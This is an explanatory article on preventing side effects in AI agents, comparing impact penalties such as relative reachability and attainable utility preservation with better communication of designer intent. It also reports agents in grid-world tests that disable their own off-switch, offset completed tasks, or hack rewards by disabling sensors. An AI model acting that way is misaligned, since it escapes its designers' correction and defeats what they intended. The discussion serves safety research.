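# Impact penalties and better communication of intent as ways to prevent side effects in AI systems

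## Side effects and the two strategies for preventing them

A side effect of an AI system is a result of its behaviour that was not part of the task and departs from what the designer intended. The designer is the person or group whose intent the system should serve, including a user who gives it a job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The designer rewards the robot for moving the box but has specified nothing about vases. If the quickest route runs through the vase, the robot will probably knock it over.

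Amodei and colleagues grant that the designer could deduct points for broken vases, but a robot can ruin many other things in a room. It might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Identifying and penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible, so researchers have looked for more general remedies, most of which follow one of two strategies. An impact penalty deducts points from the system for changing the world, regardless of what the designer wants. Intent communication gives the system more information about what the designer wants.

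### How a reward leads to a broken vase

Most of this research uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns from a numerical score. At each moment, the agent is in some state (where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole) and takes an action, such as moving left. The action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent's objective is to maximize the total. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The specified reward is the reward function that the designer actually wrote down.

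*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) models the problem in a small grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step. A box blocks the way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while the longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent could still push it back. The specified reward doesn't depend on the box, so the optimal policy takes the shorter route. The agent never observes a second score, the performance function, which deducts a further ten points if the box is in a corner. By that score, a detour of up to nine extra steps is worth taking.

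The hidden score represents the designer's intent, which includes what the designer wants from the task and what they want left alone, whether or not anyone stated it. Outside such a toy world, nobody has this score written down, not even the designer. Leike and colleagues ran two learning algorithms of the time on their test environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible reward. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with the problem.

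### What counts as a side effect

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines side effects by intent, saying that one occurs when the outcome a system achieves differs from what its designer intended. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has developed impact penalties, told the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent did not need for its objective. A robot that breaks a vase it could have gone round has caused a side effect in this sense. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, defines a side effect as any change in the real world, good or bad, that a plan causes and the goal does not explicitly prescribe.

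All of these definitions cover the vase, but they differ on other cases. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) mentions a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't move the box without dirtying the rug, so Krakovna's definition doesn't count the dirt as a side effect. Lindner and colleagues count it if the designer cares about the rug. Klassen and colleagues count it either way, and they also count the air that the robot stirs up as it moves.

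The choice of definition tends to favour one strategy or the other. If side effects are changes that a goal leaves unmentioned, an engineer can identify them from a description of the goal and the world, without consulting anybody. If they are departures from the designer's intent, the engineer has to know something about the designer, which makes side effects partly a problem of communication.

Side effects are different from two related problems, reward hacking and accidents during learning. In reward hacking, the agent scores well without doing the task. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The robot with the box does its task but also causes damage. Accidents during learning happen because the agent does not yet know what its actions will do. A robot that is still experimenting with ways to mop may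 push a wet mop into an electrical outlet, even if its reward function counts the damage correctly.

Lindner and colleagues separate such accidents from the side effects of a wrong reward with a thought experiment in which an oracle supplies the optimal policy for the specified reward. If the damage would still occur, the reward is at fault. Given the optimal policy, a robot with a correct reward would keep the mop out of the outlet, but a robot with the wrong reward would still break the vase. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also starts from the premise that even an optimal policy can produce side effects when the reward is incomplete. Further training on that reward would therefore not prevent them, and may make the robot take the route through the vase more consistently.

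### The part of the reward that designers leave out

Lindner and colleagues divide a complete reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part covers the job, in this case getting the box to the far side of the room. The environment part covers how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever the job, such as not breaking the vase, damaging the walls or hurting people. Designers can fairly easily anticipate what matters for the task, because they are building the system to solve that particular problem. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, and a specified reward usually contains only fragments of it.

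The gap arises mostly for reasons other than carelessness. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people easily forget these preferences because the world already satisfies them. Someone looking at a room full of intact vases is unlikely to think of asking for the vases to stay intact. Klassen and colleagues add that a designer may not realise the robot can break the vase, or may not know which terms the system has for describing the room. Somebody without training may expect the system to fill in the obvious, as another human would. In older planning software, the same people often wrote the goal and the description of the world together, and typically described only what mattered for the goal. Klassen and colleagues expect the gap to widen as systems learn their descriptions of the world from data.

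The difficulty resembles an older problem in logic, the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions needs rules for what each action changes and also for what it leaves unchanged, since otherwise the program cannot conclude that anything stayed the same. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example of a robot that drops something, where the programmer has to add a rule that the drop does not affect an object's colour. If every action needs such a rule for every property, 50 actions and 200 properties would require up to 10,000 rules, and most of them would be too obvious for anyone to think of.

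Amodei and colleagues noted the resemblance to the frame problem in a footnote, and Shah and colleagues explained that designers of rewards have to specify both what to do and the much larger space of what not to do. The parallel is limited, because anyone can check that dropping an object leaves its colour unchanged, but whether a robot may break a given vase depends on what somebody wants, which physics can't settle. A logician can shorten the list of rules by assuming that everything unmentioned stays as it was. The corresponding default for a reward makes the much bolder assumption that everything unmentioned *should* stay as it was.

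### Change little, or find out what matters

An impact penalty discourages change by default. The designer subtracts from the specified reward a term that grows with the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline, such as the state if the robot had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues call a penalty on large changes a "coarse approximation" of the part of the intended reward that concerns the environment. The approximation rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. In its pure form the penalty is intent-agnostic, meaning it is computed without information about what the designer wants. The robot goes around the vase because breaking it would be a large change, whether or not anyone cares about the vase. Much of the appeal is that the same penalty could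 be reused across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot do different work, but neither should knock over the furniture, and Amodei and colleagues hoped that one solution might transfer between them. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described the aim as a minimal form of alignment, because human values are complicated and a general rule of low impact might prevent catastrophes even where the system does not do exactly what people want.

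Intent communication tries to supply the missing environment part itself. It includes every process by which information about the designer's intent reaches the system, such as instructions, demonstrations, feedback and answers to the system's questions. The robot goes round the vase because the designer mentioned it, because the robot asked, or because it worked out from the evidence that it should. Shah and colleagues developed a method in which a robot that finds unbroken vases in a room where a person has been moving about infers that the person took care not to break them. Lindner and colleagues want designers to have better ways of seeing how a system would react in a new situation, so that they can correct its reward in time, and they want systems to recognise when they are uncertain and ask. Unlike a penalty, intent communication does not discourage large changes as such, so a system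 that knows the designer wants a wall gone can take it down.

### Where the contrast comes from

Amodei and colleagues listed both kinds of remedy in 2016 without choosing between them. Designers could write an impact penalty by hand or let a system learn one over many tasks. They could also penalise an agent for getting into a position to do damage, as when a cleaning robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Other methods on the list had the agent work with a human towards the human's goals, or remain uncertain about its own reward. Amodei and colleagues considered avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests, so a side effect that everyone likes needs no prevention. They also thought that practical systems with a rich enough model of people were still a long way off, which may help explain the later interest in penalties.

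In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly divide AI safety as a whole into "value specification", research that makes intended goals easier to write down, and "error tolerance", research on systems that stay safe even when the goal is somewhat wrong. They warn that the line between the two can be blurry, since people also value protection against fallible programmers.

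In 2021, Lindner and colleagues reviewed the design choices behind impact penalties, found unsolved problems in each, and suggested human-computer interaction as one of several ways forward. They argued that if side effects are gaps between outcome and intent, better communication of intent is an important part of eliminating them. They still saw a use for penalties. For example, a high penalty could signal that the designer should give feedback, instead of being deducted from the score.

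None of these works treats the two strategies as mutually exclusive, and several combine them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* has the agent learn its penalty from human feedback, so the penalty carries information about intent. Krakovna told AXRP that designers can build human preferences into an impact penalty, and that a separate low-impact term might make the resulting reward easier to interpret. She was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values outright. There is also a practical reason to combine the strategies, since Klassen and colleagues point out that having users choose among proposed plans may take more human effort than is available.

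### The two disputed claims

Critics object that impact penalties ignore intent and therefore restrict the wrong things. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that knocking over a vase is acceptable when someone is trying to save a life. A penalty that measures only change cannot distinguish that case from breaking a vase on an ordinary errand. It may therefore prevent changes that the designer wants or does not mind, while permitting small changes that the designer would forbid. Shah and colleagues similarly object that penalties on irreversible change also penalize irreversible effects that people want. Krakovna, who designs impact measures, accepts much of this criticism and said on AXRP that such a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values.

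The counterargument is that designers can never convey their intent in full. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* concludes from an example that an agent would have to understand the value of everything in its environment relative to its objective, and no designer can list all that. Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that designers cannot always anticipate how harmful side effects will be, so they want a general way to limit them. Questions from the system help only if it notices that there is something to ask, and even recent agents may not. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which compares ways of training language-model agents to use software tools, reports that none of the trained variants learned to ask on tasks with an ambiguous contact. If the counterargument is right, the system will always have to act without knowing some of the designer's intent, and it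 needs a rule for doing so. Defenders of penalties propose "change little". Critics reply that following this rule also depends on knowing which changes matter.

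## How an impact penalty works without knowledge of intent

Most proposed impact penalties fit one formula, which Lindner and colleagues use to compare them:

total reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline)

The penalty formula doesn't refer to vases or to anyone's opinion of them. The deviation measure d is a number for how much the actual state differs from the baseline, such as the room if the robot had stood still. The penalty weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how many points each unit of deviation subtracts from the task reward. When λ is zero, the robot behaves as if there were no penalty, and as λ grows, it gives up more of the task to keep the deviation small.

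The penalty reduces the robot's reward but does not prohibit any action, so the robot can still make a large change if the task reward is large enough. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an omelette. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a flat rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette even if the designer wanted it. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase are not worth the penalty for breaking it. The robot does not have to know that the cook meant the eggs to break, because the size of the reward carries that information. The designer therefore still has to set the reward and the penalty's weight in sensible proportion to each other.

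### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, meaning the room as the robot found it. This works as long as only the robot changes things. If other people are around, the robot is also penalized for the changes they make, which gives it a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so a robot penalized for departures from that state may take the dish off the belt.

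For this reason, most later work uses one of two baselines based on inaction. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the robot gets no penalty for the empty dish. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the robot had skipped only its latest action. This baseline therefore includes the effects of the robot's earlier actions.

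The inaction and stepwise baselines give different results when the task itself is to change something. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing from the start, so an intact vase counts as a deviation under the inaction baseline. The robot is penalized at every step until the vase breaks, so it has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized only once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

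A comparison over a single step misses delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the robot did nothing at that step, so the comparison finds no difference. To catch such damage, the robot can use a model of its surroundings to simulate staying idle for a while, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. If the vase breaks in one and survives in the other, the robot is penalized when it puts the vase down. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at one later point, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps and give distant ones less weight. Both methods assume that inaction is harmless, which is false for a robot driving a car.

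### Relative reachability

The designer also needs a measure of difference from the baseline that doesn't treat a chair pushed aside the same as a burnt one, as simply counting what has moved would. Krakovna and colleagues base their measure on how easily the robot could get from one state to another. The reachability of a state is 1 if the robot is already in it and 0 if no route leads there. Otherwise, it is a discount factor slightly below 1, raised to the power of the number of steps in the best route. With a factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

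The simplest deviation measure built on this is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the actual state. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because any irreversible change already produces the maximum of 1, whether the robot has broken one vase or a hundred. Their own measure, relative reachability, takes every possible state in turn. It compares how reachable that state is from the baseline with how reachable it is from where the robot has actually ended up, keeps only the losses, and averages them:

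d = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the actual state, 0)

A shelf with three vases shows the difference. In this simplified example, the robot can break vases but not mend them, and its position and the length of the routes are ignored. Each vase is whole or broken, which makes eight possible arrangements, all reachable while the vases are whole. After the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four arrangements with that vase intact, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/8. The penalty rises to 6/8 after two vases and 7/8 after three. Against a baseline in which the robot did nothing throughout, the simpler measure gives 1 in each case, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no further reason to spare the others. With relative reachability it would still have some reason, although the third vase adds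 only a quarter as much to the penalty as the first.

The average weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care far more about some states than others, and suggest that designers could add weights learned from human feedback, though the measure would then no longer be intent-agnostic. The exact calculation also compares every state with every other, so it is feasible only in very small worlds.

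### Attainable utility preservation

In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced states with goals. They observed that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve others that seem unrelated. Paint on a factory floor gets in the way of every job that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine rules out every product it could have made. If the robot preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one the designer had in mind, even if that one is not in the set.

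The designer supplies a list of n auxiliary goals, each a reward function of its own. For each goal, the robot learns how much reward it could expect to collect if it took a certain action now and from then on did its best for that goal. For goal i, action a and state s, this number is Qᵢ(s, a). The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The robot then maximises

AUP reward(s, a) = specified reward(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

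where the sum runs over all n goals. The penalty is the average change, up or down, in what the robot could still achieve, compared with doing nothing for one step. This version comes from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. *Conservative Agency* had divided the sum by the robot's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals when idle, so that the units in which somebody happened to score the goals would not matter.

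Suppose the robot with the box earns 8 points for the route through the vase and 6 for the way round, and that one of three auxiliary goals is "vase intact". Breaking the vase lowers the achievable value of that goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. The average change is 1/3, so the route through the vase is worth 8 − λ/3. Going round changes none of these values and is still worth 6, so the robot goes round if λ exceeds 6.

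Without "vase intact" on the list, breaking the vase changes neither of the remaining goals, so the penalty is zero and the comparison is 8 against 6 whatever the value of λ. Raising λ cannot protect something that no auxiliary goal depends on. A long list can also weaken the protection. If only one goal in thirty loses a point when the vase breaks, λ has to exceed 60 to protect it, but if fifteen do, λ only has to exceed 4. How well AUP works therefore depends on whether damage that people mind tends to affect many goals at once, and the experiments below give some evidence on this.

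The vertical bars in the formula mean that the robot is also penalized for becoming *more* able to achieve things. Nobody minds if a robot gets better at what its designer wants, but Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the case of an off-switch. A robot that expects to be shut down in two steps could achieve far more if it disabled the switch. If only losses were penalized, nothing would discourage this, and the designer would lose the chance to correct the robot. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an online essay that set out AUP informally, gives other examples. Painting some cars pink changes little, but covering the universe in pink cars uses up resources that any other goal would need. Improving an algorithm for one job has less effect on what the robot can achieve than inventing a powerful method that would help with almost any goal.

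Whether the penalty should cover all changes or only negative ones is still an open question. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline and the average over several goals, but its penalty covers only negative changes because it is meant to punish harm. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that penalizing all differences can discourage a robot from making useful changes.

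AUP becomes a form of relative reachability if there is one auxiliary goal for every state and each goal is to reach that state. Both measures protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes of AUP. They protect a vase because the robot itself might have a use for it. They may not penalize the robot for destroying something that matters only to people and affects nothing the robot could be asked to do.

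### The case for leaving intent out

A designer could avoid that gap by measuring change in terms of what people care about. The main argument against doing so is that if the penalty relies on the same learned picture of human values as the reward, one mistake disables both. Designers need an impact penalty most when their attempt to state or teach what they want has gone wrong. Suppose a household robot has wrongly concluded from its training that nobody cares about vases. A penalty on changes that people dislike would not apply when it broke one, but relative reachability would penalize it as much as before. Two safeguards that each miss one case in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if the second repeats the mistakes of the first. Besides, an engineer with a measure that reliably distinguished good changes from bad could have the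 robot pursue the good ones, and would hardly need a penalty.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) similarly proposes low impact as an alternative to building goals that are safe in themselves, so that even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal would leave most of the world as it was. Alexander Turner, who co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, included independence from human values in an early list of requirements for impact measures, which *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) summarises. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Turner said that he no longer used the list as his guide. He preferred to ask which designs prevent two kinds of catastrophe, in which an AI either makes what people want unattainable or stops people from correcting it.

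Both measures are only partly independent of knowledge of intent. They rely on the robot's own model of its surroundings, so they won't protect a vase the robot cannot perceive. Someone has to choose λ and the auxiliary goals, and that person will have some idea of what is worth protecting.

An impact penalty that doesn't depend on people's values would be of little use if changes were as likely to be good as bad, so the case for it also assumes that people have already arranged their homes and cities to suit themselves. Turner and colleagues point out in *Conservative Agency* that each baseline involves its own version of this assumption. A designer who uses the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world is in good order when the robot arrives. With the inaction baseline, the designer assumes that processes already under way will keep it in good order. With the stepwise baseline,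 the designer assumes that people and other processes will keep putting things in order in response to what the robot does. The assumption is plausible for a tidy living room but much less so for a building site or a burning house.

A robot could also learn to avoid side effects from human demonstrations or feedback. Krakovna and colleagues point out that how well it then behaves in a new place depends on the variety of situations in which people supervised it, which is hard to quantify. They expected a built-in penalty to be more robust and thought it could reduce the amount of human input needed. They did not test this, since their experiments compared penalties with one another and not with human oversight.

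### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested a learning agent in three grid worlds: the sushi belt, the vase on its belt and the box that can end up in a corner. They tried every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures (the simple unreachability measure, relative reachability and AUP's measure). With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and AUP's measure both led the agent to take the sushi away. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase and then put it back on the belt. In the box world, the simple measure failed under every baseline. The penalty was at its maximum whichever way the agent moved the box, so the agent took the short route, which wedges the box in the corner. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP's measure avoided all three faults.

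For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best result on the hidden score, which the agents never saw. The experiments therefore show that a suitable weight exists in these worlds, but not how a designer without the hidden score would find it.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid worlds of their own. In four, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase without putting it back afterwards. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it did not see the deduction. The auxiliary goals were thirty randomly drawn reward functions that contained no information about crates or people. An agent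 that planned nine steps ahead with AUP achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary learning agent without a penalty did so in two. An agent using the original form of relative reachability, which has an inaction baseline and penalizes only losses, did so in three.

The researchers changed one part of AUP at a time so they could trace each failure to a design choice. The inaction baseline brought back offsetting, and the starting-state baseline led the agent to stop the pallet. When they penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same off-switch pattern when they tested both measures with the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains, so the results are stronger evidence for those two choices than for measuring goals instead of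 states.

More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to keep the crate out of the corner in the crate world. If goals had little in common, it would probably take an enormous number of random draws to find one that resembled "don't wedge the crate". Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. An impact penalty needs that correlation to protect a vase that nobody listed as something to preserve.

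However, such a pattern is easier to find in a grid with a few dozen states. The agents knew exactly how their world worked, and each world had a single side effect. A version of AUP that learned without a model of its world disabled the off-switch. Barnett doubted that the grid-world tests were significant at all, and said the intuitive arguments for the two measures interested him more.

### The SafeLife experiments

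*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test for measuring progress on side effects. They thought that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so small disturbances can spread unpredictably. An agent moves through the grid and creates or destroys cells. Some levels contain green living patterns that are not part of the specified reward, and the agent can destroy them along the way.

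Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife in 2020. A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, so they could not draw a random reward for each one as before. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty, while the penalty's weight, λ, rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers had not chosen the goal for its meaning, and it had no evident connection with green cells.

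The researchers compared this agent with one trained on the task reward alone with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. A third agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. To score side effects, they ran each level without the agent and measured how much the green cells at the end of the agent's run differed from that outcome. Of the four kinds of task, the "append" tasks required the agent to create grey cells in marked areas, and the "prune" task required it to remove red ones.

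| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of PPO's | Task reward with AUP, compared with PPO | Agent that paid for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Prune | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Append, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
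| Append, with cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, and on three of them it did so without lowering reward. The crude penalty did as well or better on side effects in the three tasks where nothing moved by itself. Turner and colleagues explain that its count of changed cells comes close to the hidden score in such tasks, an advantage it would not have elsewhere. In the task with random cells, the agent with the crude penalty mostly wandered about. The AUP agent was freer to work because AUP only slightly penalizes changes that the agent can easily reverse, such as pushing a crate aside.

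It is less certain how well the results generalize. The researchers generally used four sets of eight levels per task and tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Results varied with the set. In a second round on the first task, with the same settings but newly generated levels, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28% in the first round. When every episode took place on a new level, side effects rose, although even the worst AUP setting still did better than PPO. With a much larger λ, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also shapes only the agent's final behavior, so the agent can still do serious damage while it learns.

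It is also unclear why one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspected that ruining a pattern lowers the achievable value of most goals, so a drop in any one of them can reveal the damage. If so, using more goals should have worked better, as it had in the small grids, but four or eight goals did worse than one. This surprised the researchers, and they did not explain it. They also suspected that the penalty happened to act as an extra training signal, since the AUP agent sometimes learned the task faster than PPO did. In that case, part of the agent's success would have come from the extra signal rather than from preserving options.

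Later work has mostly returned to basic questions about these penalties. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, note that researchers had not agreed on which formal problem the penalties solve, and derive a similar trade-off for an agent that learns its true goal late. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, still lists the definition of low impact as an open problem. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* finds that researchers have mostly looked for risky actions when evaluating agents rather than when training them. However, POLAR, a guard from 2026, blocks hard-to-reverse actions while the agent is running.

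## Whether a penalty that ignores intent forbids too much and too little

The objection that impact penalties restrict the wrong things rests on two premises. The first is that the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. Draining a swimming pool to clean it is a large change that harms nobody, while deleting one line from a patient's medical record is a tiny change that may kill someone. The second premise is that a penalty that ignores intent can depend only on a change's size. If both premises hold, the penalty will prevent changes that the designer wants or does not mind, and permit changes that the designer would forbid.

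Critics argue that adjusting the penalty weight λ cannot correct these errors, because λ scales the penalty for every change by the same factor, whether the change is good or bad.

### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues make the argument with the example of a chemical plant run by an AI system. The system can choose among several reactions, each with its own waste products. It earns points for the rate of production and loses points for the mass of waste, relative to an idle plant. Suppose, using invented figures, that two reactions each earn 10 points, but one releases 2 kg of toxic waste and the other releases 5 kg of oxygen. An idle plant earns and releases nothing.

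| Option | Total reward | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic reaction | 10 − 2λ | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Oxygen reaction | 10 − 5λ | 5 | −10 | −20 |
| Idle plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any λ between 0 and 5, the system does best with the toxic reaction. Above 5, it shuts the plant down. No positive value of λ leads it to the oxygen reaction, which the designer would choose. More generally, no positive λ leads a system to a harmless option when a harmful one earns at least as much task reward and produces a smaller measured change.

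A small change to the example shows that a stronger penalty can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the oxygen reaction earns 14 points instead. The system now chooses it if λ is below 4/3, chooses the toxic reaction if λ is between 4/3 and 5, and stops the plant if λ is above 5. A designer who raises λ from 1 to 2 as a precaution would cause the plant to start releasing poison.

Defenders of penalties can fairly reply that nobody should measure impact by weight. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) would probably penalize poisoning a river more than releasing oxygen, because a poisoned river closes off many options and a little extra oxygen closes off hardly any. The plant example is therefore a stronger argument against measures of physical quantity than against measures of lost options. But the toxin could still count as the smaller change if the system's world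 model left out the river, or if the harm to people downstream did not hinder any of the system's possible goals.

The designer can also repair the example directly by counting each kilogram of toxic waste as 1 and each kilogram of oxygen as 0. In the original version, the two reactions would then be worth 10 − 2λ and 10, so the system would choose oxygen for every positive λ. This repair depends on somebody knowing which waste is poisonous. Lindner and colleagues describe a general family of deviation measures that leaves room for such knowledge:

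d = sum over all sources of value x of wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual state))

Here Vₓ is how good a state is according to one source of value, such as the cleanliness of the river, and wₓ is the weight of that source. The function f turns a difference into a penalty. AUP is the special case with equal weights and the absolute difference as f. A designer could treat good and bad changes differently by changing the weights or f, but would then need value functions that are roughly right in every state the system might reach. Writing such functions is close to writing the part of the reward that concerns the environment, and designers turned to penalties because they could not do that reliably. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of these values as an open problem.

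### Finding a weight that works

In many situations, unlike in the plant, some value of λ does produce good behaviour, but the designer still has to find it. This is hard partly because λ converts one unit into another. If an engineer starts recording waste in grams instead of kilograms, λ has to be a thousand times smaller to have the same effect. A weight that suited one system is also a poor guide to the right weight for the next.

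The usual procedure, as Krakovna described it on AXRP, is to start with a λ so high that the system does nothing and then lower it until the system does something useful. The designer hopes the system becomes useful before it causes damage. Lindner and colleagues object that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may skip the good values. Suppose a robot stands still when λ is above 9.8 and breaks the vase when λ is below 9.2. A designer who starts at 20 and goes down by 1 each time will try 10 and then 9, so the robot will go from standing still to breaking the vase. Smaller steps would help, but the designer does not know in advance how small they need to be. According to Lindner and colleagues, Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that the range of useful values can be very small and hard to find safely.

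Krakovna was somewhat more hopeful. In the grid world with the box, she and her colleagues found a range of values for the weight λ that worked, wide enough that a designer would probably find it. She did not know whether this would hold in more complex environments, and expected designers to tune λ in simulations that resemble the system's intended environment. Designers can safely try bad values of λ in a simulation, but they must still recognise the damage, which is easier for a broken vase than for a side effect nobody has thought of.

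### Benefits that count as deviations

Suppose the system in the chemical plant discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while it does its other work. Lindner and colleagues think it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it because the air would differ from the air around an idle plant. They admit that such welcome surprises may be rare. Penalizing only losses would avoid the problem, but the penalty would then no longer discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. A measure that ignores what an ability is for may score a gain people would welcome the same as one they would fear.

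Over-restriction can even undo the outcome the designer wanted, as when the robot puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues trace this offsetting to the way designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards completing a task, such as lifting the vase off the belt, but wants it done for its consequences, such as an intact vase. Except in very simple tasks, nobody can list every consequence and reward each one, so most earn nothing. The penalty still applies to them because they would not have happened if the robot had done nothing.

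The problem gets worse as tasks become more valuable. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of an AI that develops a cure for cancer, after which people live longer and do things they would not have done if the AI had stood idle. Under an inaction baseline, these changes add to the penalty, so an AI rewarded only for inventing the cure has a reason to make sure that nobody benefits from it.

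Krakovna's preferred remedy was to improve the reward. If the robot earned points for every moment in which the vase is whole, it would lose more reward by putting the vase back on the belt than it would avoid in penalties. On this view, the reward should describe success, and the penalty should cover everything else. Filan doubted that anyone could write such a reward for a cure or for a general-purpose invention such as the internet, where the good consequences are too many and too indirect to specify. Krakovna agreed that it would be difficult and was not sure it was feasible.

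Lindner and colleagues raise further difficulties with this remedy. A reward large enough to stop the robot undoing its work may make it ignore other damage that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no clear end, because the system earns its reward gradually as it works. A robot that keeps earning reward after finishing the job also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### The open door

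The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, but sometimes the designer wants the robot to undo what it has done. In an example Krakovna described on AXRP, a robot opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock things over. Lindner and colleagues use the same example, with a vase as the object at risk.

Suppose the robot simulates the future at each step to catch delayed damage. When it opens the door, the simulation includes a broken vase, and the robot loses points for it. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase has become part of the baseline. Closing the door would not recover the lost points, and Krakovna adds that the robot would lose more, because a closed door now differs from the baseline. The robot therefore goes to the shop and leaves the door open, and the vase breaks even though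 the robot has already been penalized for it.

Under the inaction baseline, the robot would close the door, because if it had never moved, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would not have broken. But under the same baseline, the robot would also put the rescued vase back on the belt. Neither baseline gives the right result in both cases, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a new one.

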